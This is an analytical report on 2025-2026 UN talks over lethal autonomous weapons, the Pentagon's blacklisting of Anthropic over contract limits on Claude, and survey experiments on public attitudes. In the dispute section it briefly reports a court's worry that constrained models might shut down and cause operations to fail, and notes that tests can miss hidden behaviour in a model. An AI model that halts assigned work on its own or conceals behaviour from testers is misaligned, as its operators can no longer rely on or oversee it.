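| What counts as an autonomous weapon | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | Weapons and "functionally integrated technological components" | Weapons and components "operating together" |
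| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control", with detailed measures | "Control and human judgment", with fewer measures |
| Testing and predictability | Tests, realistic simulations and training | Also predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | None of those four words |
| Targets | "Military objects" only, with a cap on the number of engagements | No limit to military objects, but still a cap on engagements | Neither limit |

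### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In November 2024 the group's provisional wording covered a system that could "identify and/or select" a target and then engage it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covered only weapons that could identify, select and engage a target. India, Japan and Singapore, a minority, had wanted "identify" as a separate condition to keep guided missiles out, and the new wording made it one.

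Paragraph 25 of the adopted report keeps the three verbs but describes a system "capable of" performing them. On the last day of the talks, In den Bosch said for the record that these words apply to the whole definition. He said the group had considered definitions based on a weapon's intended purpose or primary function but had not adopted them (UN transcript). Under such a definition, a government could have exempted a gun like the Phalanx by calling its automatic mode secondary.

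States had also struggled with the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a long search in September 2025 for wording that would cover weapons that armies mostly use against objects. The adopted wording covers only systems that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Because only the capability matters, a munition that could kill a radar's crew still counts when it hits an empty radar.

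The paragraph mentions a "specific group of targets", which In den Bosch explained as a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked themselves, such as a particular formation. The definition apparently covers a weapon that chooses among all tanks of a type, but not one sent against that formation. This qualification follows American practice, as Directive 3000.09 draws the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons in almost the same place.

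Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, thinks the delegations agreed on words without agreeing on their meaning. His earlier working paper (Sari, 2026) quotes the chair's phrase about "functionally integrated" components. The group later replaced that phrase with "operating together", and Sari explains what it lost by doing so in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

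Functional integration meant that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A launcher belongs to a missile system, but a weather station that sends the system wind data does not, because the system can fire without the data. "Operating together", the phrase that replaced "functional integration", could describe both the launcher and the weather station. In den Bosch said that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts that the two phrases mean the same, because modern forces increasingly connect many sensors, computers and weapons in a network.

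When an autonomous weapon consists of networked parts, the combination can change with each attack, so nobody can list in advance which parts make up the weapon. For example, a drone, a radar and a satellite might feed one server, which assigns each target to the nearest of three launchers. The radar might find a truck on Monday for the first launcher to destroy, and the satellite might find another on Tuesday for the third launcher.

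Sari's second point is that if "capable" is read literally, equipment may count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute to identifying, selecting or engaging a target. The satellite might then need a legal review under Article 36, although it is not a weapon and may mostly photograph crops. Sari finds it unclear whether states intended this, but he does not call it a mistake.

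The text partly addresses this, since "capable of" describes the combination as a whole, and a satellite alone cannot engage anything. But it leaves open which parts belong to the combination. The wider wording helps governments that argue from humanitarian law, because it brings more systems under whatever rules follow. It may also make armies with networked forces less willing to accept strict rules.

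### Whose control?

In a smaller change, two words in the clause on human control switched order. The December draft required "human judgement and control", suited to the context, to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. In *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), the South Korean magazine 한겨레21 compared the June draft with the adopted report and followed the dispute over this phrase.

Pakistan told the group in 2025 that judgement means deciding whether an attack is lawful, and control means being able to start, stop or change it.

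In September 2026 some delegations, including the American one, wanted "control and human judgment" instead. Others, including Portugal and Pakistan, objected that "human" would then describe only the judgement, so a machine could exercise the control, but the new order prevailed.

The difference would matter to an officer who releases a munition that stays over a road for half an hour. Under the later wording, if he sets the boundaries before launch and software keeps the munition inside them, he has exercised judgement and there is control, although he can no longer stop it. That is close to the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under the earlier wording, other states would have had a better case that he needed some means of intervening, though he could have answered that setting the boundaries was itself a form of human control.

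At the preparatory meeting, the American delegate praised the group for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment". Italy, which had hoped for a more ambitious text, said that people could exercise control and judgment "directly or indirectly". Turkey went further, stating for the record that the reference to them creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

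Two other changes to the text reduced the place of human rights. The December draft asked for compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). Human Rights Watch reports that the final version refers only to humanitarian law, and that negotiators also cut the reference to ethical considerations. In den Bosch's own summary was slightly broader, "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include human rights law during war. By either account, the text does not cover a police force that mounts an automatic gun on a border fence in peacetime.

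### Predictability comes and goes

Under the December draft, states would test autonomous weapons, simulate their use realistically, and train the people who operate them. They would also take steps against biased data and automation bias. The draft did not require weapons to be predictable.

Paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which the organisation wrote in August in response to the draft. The ICRC considered such requirements essential for making human control meaningful.

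Russia, India and Israel objected on 2 September that terms such as "traceability" were unclear, 한겨레21 reports. The next day a University of Nottingham representative defined the terms, including traceability, which meant recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions so that someone could reconstruct them. Turkey then argued that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it.

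Pakistan's answer was good, and a limit on measured error rates would have put it into practice. But the chair tried a different compromise, which kept the four terms and added explanations of them. By the end of the week, all four had been dropped from the text. By his account, the remaining text included measures to reduce risk and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

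Engineering requirements proved hard to agree on, even though every army wants weapons that work. The United States had asked other governments to adopt auditable methods and thorough testing in its Political Declaration of 2023, but those measures were voluntary, and the Geneva list could become the basis of a treaty. A clause on reviewing weapons after major changes also fell out of the Geneva text, although Directive 3000.09 already requires such reviews of American weapons. The American delegate said afterwards that the group had needed more time for the subject.

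A related prohibition also disappeared. The December draft banned the use of an autonomous weapon if its "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Israel wanted to keep only "limited". Its delegation argued that commanders must make a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information they have, but that no rule makes an attack lawful only if they foresee the weapon's effects. The United States called the clause redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria found the objections hard to understand because the clause had long been in the draft and no delegation had challenged it.

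Israel's point had support in the wording of Additional Protocol I, which forbids attacks with weapons whose effects an army cannot limit as the protocol requires but does not mention anticipating those effects in that ban. In practice, limiting effects is hard to separate from anticipating them, because a commander who has no idea what a weapon will hit cannot choose an area or a time that limits the damage.

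### People and military objects

Under the December draft, states were to keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and use them only against "military objects". The ICRC interprets this clause as limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. The draft's wording was less exact, since someone could call a bus full of soldiers a military object. By July, the text no longer contained the limit.

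The ICRC asked states to restore it in the stricter form. Its example is a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. Unlike a warship, which stays military, the bus is a lawful target only during the trip, and it may be back on its normal route by the time a weapon finds it.

Neither the December draft nor the July draft prohibited weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed to ban the development and use of any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. The ban would also cover weapons that search for a stored profile of a person.

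The ICRC gave three reasons:

- It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk hitting civilians, the wounded or soldiers who are surrendering. The weapon might also violate the ban on "no quarter", that is, on leaving no survivors.
- Once these weapons exist, governments may use them for policing, probably in breach of human rights law.
- Armed groups and criminals may acquire or modify them.

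The first reason applies even to a trench on an active front, where an army could argue that there are no civilians, because a soldier may drop his rifle while the munition is on its way. The second reason brings human rights into a forum that mostly excludes them. It also explains why the ICRC wanted to ban development, because a rule that covered only use in war would leave a police force free to buy the same weapon.

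The ICRC's working paper relies on likely violations of existing law, which military lawyers are more willing to discuss than the claim that death by machine violates human dignity. The ICRC has made the dignity argument elsewhere, but this paper does not depend on it. In den Bosch mentioned neither proposal when he listed the main changes in his revised draft of 3 September.

Despite these gaps, the ICRC judged the elements in the July text strong enough to build on and urged states to keep it as a baseline for negotiations in 2027. Soon afterwards, the text became much shorter.

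### The last days in September

The chair, In den Bosch, made some of the cuts himself. He deleted a clause in the December draft that said states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In the UN's transcript for 3 September, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it was treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He left the matter for possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

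Their regret was understandable, but In den Bosch was drafting for a group that had no mandate to write law, and a weaker version of an existing duty could have done harm if a government later cited it.

That same day the mood was optimistic. Switzerland saw "a possible landing zone", and South Korea thought the group had reached it. Several delegations warned that further cuts would endanger the text's balance. Russia welcomed a step in the right direction but wanted more "fine-tuning". The American delegate called the remaining work "a technical exercise" in stating legal principles accurately.

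*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), an article from China's state news agency Xinhua, relays a Washington Post report based on documents and three informed people. According to that report, American and Russian diplomats made extensive changes in a closed session on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and civil society observers had left. They removed the demand for predictable and reliable operation, the reference to ethics, and a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before a strike. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

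China has an interest in a story that embarrasses Washington, but Human Rights Watch and 한겨레21 describe similar deletions and also name the United States and Russia among the countries behind them. Israel, India and Turkey argued in open session for some of the same changes. The chair stopped the clock on Friday evening, a customary way to finish late without breaking the schedule, and the group adopted its report early on Saturday, 5 September.

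Governments described the outcome differently a few days later. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result". France said it confirmed the two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations, while Panama saw "very important gaps", especially in how to apply human control. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it an important step in regulating these weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

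Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI. Its delegate, speaking through an interpreter, said "we do not see any convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons for complying with humanitarian law, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. He also said the expert group "should remain a forum for discussions".

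The United States did not openly oppose a new instrument. It asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions, saying that developing an instrument would require legal and technical work "in even more detail than in the past". It also proposed specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These requests were sensible for a complicated subject, but they would also have delayed any decision on a treaty.

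### Three timetables for November

When the review conference opened on 16 November 2026, states had not decided the length or purpose of the next mandate. The leading proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states supported a one-year deadline. In September, the United States had asked for a mandate of several years, without specifying how many.

Governments that feared the weapons would spread before any rule existed wanted the shortest mandate. A longer one would give armies time to gain experience and share technical practices before any new rule bound them.

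Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, which threw the conference into disarray. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, favours a treaty and blames Russia and the United States for the outcome. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, compared with the 42 Brazil had spoken for in 2025.

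The majority then gave up its wording piece by piece, in Løvold's account:

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
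| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. The mixture of binding and non-binding provisions had a clearer origin, as Switzerland had said in September that it could accept one, although it preferred a treaty.

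Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates heard that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. That may have been true, but it is also a convenient claim in late-night talks, because other delegates cannot change a diplomat's instructions.

The expert group now has until 2028 to write the instrument. Whether it will be legally binding depends on what the group recommends, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

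### A step forward or a veto preserved

Supporters of the compromise can point to progress, since the group must now produce an instrument, whereas its 2023 mandate covered only elements of one. States have an agreed definition to start from and a deadline, and the main military powers are taking part. The new mandate does not prevent the group from recommending a binding protocol.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the text "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States each kept a veto over any move towards binding rules in the CCW. Jurist also attributed the lack of a treaty mandate to their opposition. Turkey had said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, so Russian and American support for a treaty mandate might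 not have been enough.

Even with a mandate to negotiate, any state could still have blocked the finished protocol, because adopting it would have required consensus. Two earlier cases suggest that whether a mandate says "negotiate" matters less than the campaigners' disappointment implies. In 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war without settling its legal status, and a year later they adopted it as a binding protocol. In 2007 they agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions, but after four years they had reached no agreement. Many of the objections came from states that had already joined a stricter treaty outside the CCW and thought the draft too weak.

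The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious. Those words described what the instrument would do and expressed the two-tier approach that most treaty supporters share. Without them, a government can argue that a handbook of good practice fulfils the mandate. Supporters can still cite the September report, which contains some prohibitions, but these mostly repeat existing law.

### Leaving the CCW

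Løvold thinks states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to act outside the CCW. They could go through the General Assembly or hold separate talks like those on landmines. A treaty made this way could also cover policing and transfers, which the Geneva text leaves out.

Before the conference, few governments wanted to move the talks to another forum. Russia, which has a veto in the current one, predictably called discussion elsewhere "counterproductive". But South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, also warned against moving the talks, because competing forums could deepen divisions. South Korea and India feared fragmentation, and Japan valued the presence of the major powers. These statements date from September, when a negotiating mandate still seemed possible, so some of these governments may have changed their minds since.

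Panama doubted that more discussion without a negotiating mandate was worth the cost, and proposed limiting the group's meetings to at most five days if states merely renewed the old mandate. It also suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. A majority could then open negotiations over other states' objections, but those states could probably still block the protocol, since the conference has to adopt it the same way states adopted the original convention, by consensus.

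A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would not bind the armies that worry its supporters most. It could still influence them if allies refused to host or buy the weapons, or if using the weapons became embarrassing. That influence has limits. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

States can use more than one forum to regulate a weapon. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on landmines, and governments that found it too weak began separate talks that October, which led to a ban treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join the ban treaty, but all five joined the CCW's revised protocol.

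## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on use

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, tried to secure some human control over military AI by contract while diplomats in Geneva were debating the issue. It let the Pentagon use Claude for most military work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits, the government declared the company a risk to national security.

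### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they had always excluded the two uses. The Pentagon's security agency knew these terms when it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

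In autumn 2025 Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then required such a clause in the department's AI contracts.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

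At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified the designation, told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft that "we are very close here".

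### Reliability for weapons, rights for surveillance

Anthropic's two refusals rested on different arguments. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the refusal on fully autonomous weapons mainly by arguing that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

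He added that these weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, which is closer to what campaigners say. But he treated this as a reason for oversight and guardrails that don't exist yet. He didn't claim in the statement that being killed by a machine violates human dignity, so better models and safeguards could in principle remove his objection.

Amodei's limit on fully autonomous weapons also left much of military AI unrestricted. He defined these weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely", and called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. The limit would still have allowed software that recommends targets to a hurried analyst. It would also have allowed a strike like the one on the school in Minab, if people made the final decision there.

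Amodei's argument on surveillance was mostly about rights. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. This removes a practical barrier to surveillance, though the law hasn't changed. If an analyst needed a working day to assemble one such profile, a thousand analysts would need roughly a thousand years to cover every adult in the United States. Software could do it in far less time.

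In his emails to the Pentagon, Amodei made a reliability argument here too, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work, however, so this clause does not protect a Canadian or a Kenyan. The rights argument is therefore more about American democracy than about human rights, which belong to people of any nationality.

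Amodei also used the security frame. He wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

The Pentagon could reply to the reliability argument that it does its own testing. If Claude can't safely run a weapon, the review under Directive 3000.09 should reject that weapon, so the clause is unnecessary. This would be a good answer if officials could not waive the reviews and outsiders could see the results.

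### Who should decide what an army may do?

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability, and it doesn't depend on whether Anthropic was right about its model. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law, and judges can stop an unlawful programme, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports the administration, argued in court that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier that can withhold or put conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm.

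Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, during the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. This would be more flexible than a flat ban, but an officer facing an incoming attack would have to explain a classified emergency to a company employee and wait for an answer. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that no private company should have such a role.

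The Pentagon also denied wanting the forbidden uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. It still refused to put this in the contract. A reasonable explanation is that someone would have to interpret the terms, for example by deciding how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass", and Anthropic's clause would give the company a say in that.

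However, "all lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds. Much of the data Amodei described is legal to buy. For weapons, the main written constraint is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite, so an all-lawful-uses clause would let the Pentagon set part of its own limit.

The democratic argument justifies choosing another supplier. Anthropic never disputed that, and offered to help with the transition. Forbidding other companies to deal with Anthropic requires a further argument. According to Lawfare, government lawyers said at a hearing in July that this ban was no longer part of the case.

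### Two courts, two definitions of risk

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March, because each designation rested on a different law. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
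| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Sets aside one designation and blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Leaves the other designation in force |

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's memo supports her reading, because he wrote in it that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and officials later discussed how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

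The appeals court's majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for its views on AI regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The order of events gives this finding some support, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the government acted only after the refusal. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also quotes the judges on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

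Anthropic showed that it cannot reach, change or switch off a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped claiming otherwise in the case before Judge Lin. The government still worried about later versions, because Anthropic trains each new model. The appeals judges observed that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", meaning that it needs updated models.

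The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before use, but tests can miss a hidden behaviour in any company's model. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left trust as the only difference.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors run for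 it, but civilian agencies can use it.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break and published some of the wording the next day. Google's agreement for classified work followed in April and is known mainly from a report by the technology news site The Information.

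| | General rule | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's position | Most military uses | No fully autonomous weapons | No mass surveillance |
| OpenAI's published terms | All lawful purposes | Models may not independently direct weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance, a clause added days later |
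| Google's reported terms | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight and control | The same wording, with no Google veto over lawful operations |

OpenAI's weapons clause depends on what Pentagon policy requires, and Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". OpenAI said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so relaxing the directive later would not weaken the clause. But the directive already permitted autonomous weapons when the contract was signed.

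OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software, and keep cleared engineers involved. Running in the cloud keeps a model off the drone itself, but this is less of a barrier if, as CSIS says, the decision to strike is moving to servers that coordinate many drones. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone and described it as out of date.

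OpenAI came closer to Anthropic's position on surveillance. Its added clause also covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies, which was the gap Amodei had described. But the clause's terms "intentional" and "deliberate" still leave room for information that an agency gathers about Americans while looking for someone else.

Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their companies' approach or at least worried about the precedent. They filed a brief in a personal capacity to support Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

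### Proposals in Congress

Congress could settle much of the dispute by writing the limits into law. In March 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator and former CIA analyst, introduced a bill that would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It would also keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. The first two provisions closely match the clauses Anthropic had defended.

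The Senate committee's draft defence act would write the Pentagon's existing review into law, but officials could still permit a weapon that attacks without human approval. The draft will not bind the Pentagon unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or two-thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto.

### What a contract can limit

Anthropic's clause had some advantages over a law. The company could write it without a vote or a consensus of 128 states, and could fit it to the known weaknesses of one model. The limits lasted about two years while agencies used Claude for classified work. Comparing them with other kinds of rule makes their weakness clearer.

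| | Contract clause | Pentagon directive | Act of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | One buyer and one supplier | The Defense Department | Every agency the act names |
| Who can change it | The two parties | The Pentagon | Congress, normally with the president |
| Who can enforce it | The supplier, if it learns of a breach | Officials inside the department | Congress, and courts if someone can bring a case |
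| When the buyer switches supplier | It lapses unless the new supplier insists on it | It continues | It continues |

Enforcement was especially weak here. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's restrictions "a purely contractual limit", because the company cannot see what the military asks Claude to do. It would probably learn of a breach only from a leak or a contractor. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with the software company Palantir about Claude's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Michael still cited the episode as a reason for distrust, a reaction likely to discourage suppliers from asking how customers use their products.

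A company could instead train its model to refuse certain tasks, which doesn't require the company to see the customer's requests. But the appeals court treated Anthropic's influence over Claude through training as part of the risk, so training a model to refuse might make a designation more likely.

Suppliers can also drop their own limits. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and withdrew the promise in February 2025. People harmed by a drone strike can't hold a company to a clause in a contract they aren't party to, and they usually won't know the clause exists.

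Competition further reduces the effect of one supplier's refusal. Suppose the Pentagon can choose among five capable suppliers, each with an 80 percent chance of refusing a certain use. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the Pentagon has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one that agrees.

Suppliers watch what happens to each other. They might refuse together, which would strengthen the limit, but the designation gives each of them a reason to comply. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, described the choice facing Anthropic's replacement: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

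## Whether the frame changes the outcome

The Pentagon called Anthropic's limits a threat to operations, while Anthropic called them a response to unreliable software, and each description suited the party that used it. A sceptic would expect the same of governments, arguing that a state's weapons programmes, rivals and arms industry determine which measures it wants, and that officials then choose a frame to justify them. The alternative is that the frame itself affects the outcome by making some measures seem natural and keeping others from being considered.

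Much of the evidence fits both accounts. The United States talks about a race and rejects a treaty, which would happen if race talk led officials to reject it, and also if they had rejected it first and needed a reason. The accounts come apart in three situations:

- A government changes its frame while its weapons and rivals stay the same. If frames matter, its policy should change too.
- Two states have similar weapons but describe them differently. If interests decide, they should still take the same position.
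- A humanitarian frame spreads. If it has force, some states should give up weapons that they wanted to keep.

The sceptic also has to say in advance what a state's interests are. If every policy a government adopts counts as proof that the policy was in its interest, no evidence could count against the theory.

### What changes people's minds about autonomous weapons

Researchers can't randomly assign frames to governments, but they have assigned them to members of the public. When asked without any context, most people oppose autonomous weapons. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, about 55 percent of Americans opposed them. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 61 percent of respondents were opposed and 22 percent in favour in a 26-country poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

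Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the revision of the Pentagon's directive, tested how firm this opposition was. He put a version of Carpenter's question to some Americans without context, and 48 percent opposed the weapons while 38 percent supported them. He told others that the weapons would protect American troops, or were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary (Horowitz, 2016, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*). He concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violate the "public conscience" in the Martens Clause.

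Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had given people reasons to support the weapons but no reasons to oppose them, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. She added that 50 percent remained strongly opposed after hearing the military arguments. That is slightly more than the 48 percent who opposed the weapons without hearing those arguments, so the two figures probably come from different questions. Horowitz replied that he had tested favourable arguments because Carpenter had already found opposition, and he wanted to know how far that opposition went. This is a fair answer, but his experiment can't show how much opposition would have risen if he had also mentioned harms such as the bombing of a school.

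Mentioning rivals' programmes has a similar effect. In August 2018 researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, surveyed 2,000 adult internet users. The sample was somewhat older and more male than the American public, according to C4ISRNET's *How Americans feel about the robots of war* (2018). Brookings reported that 30 percent thought AI technologies should be developed for warfare and 39 percent did not. When asked to suppose that adversaries were already developing such weapons, 45 percent thought the United States should do so and 25 percent did not. The shift is large, although this was an opinion poll and not a randomised experiment.

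For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka compared several arguments in one experiment. In June 2022, they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone whose pilot picks the target or one whose program does so "without further human input". Participants read different information about how often each drone mistakes civilians for insurgents, then chose which to send.

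With no information about errors, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. The researchers report the other results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 7 percent corresponds to odds of 0.07/0.93, or 0.075. Being told that both drones made equally many mistakes doubled the odds to 0.15, a probability of about 13 percent. Being told that the piloted drone made somewhat more mistakes multiplied the odds by another ten, to 1.5, a probability of about 60 percent.

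| What participants read about mistakes | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | 13% |
| The piloted drone is somewhat riskier | 61% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | 66% |

The last step was too small to be statistically significant. About a third of participants still preferred the pilot when he was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake.

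Rosendorf and his colleagues also told some participants that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths, but this made no measurable difference. In a separate survey, 57 percent of 1,037 Americans said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose the drone. A month after the main experiment, the researchers asked the original participants about human dignity and found only limited evidence that those who cared more about it were more opposed to the weapons.

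These results count against Rosert and Sauer's advice that campaigners should lead with dignity. Information about error rates, which belongs to the technology frame, had by far the largest effect. But the test of dignity was weaker than the test of errors, because the researchers measured how much people already cared about dignity rather than trying to persuade them with the argument.

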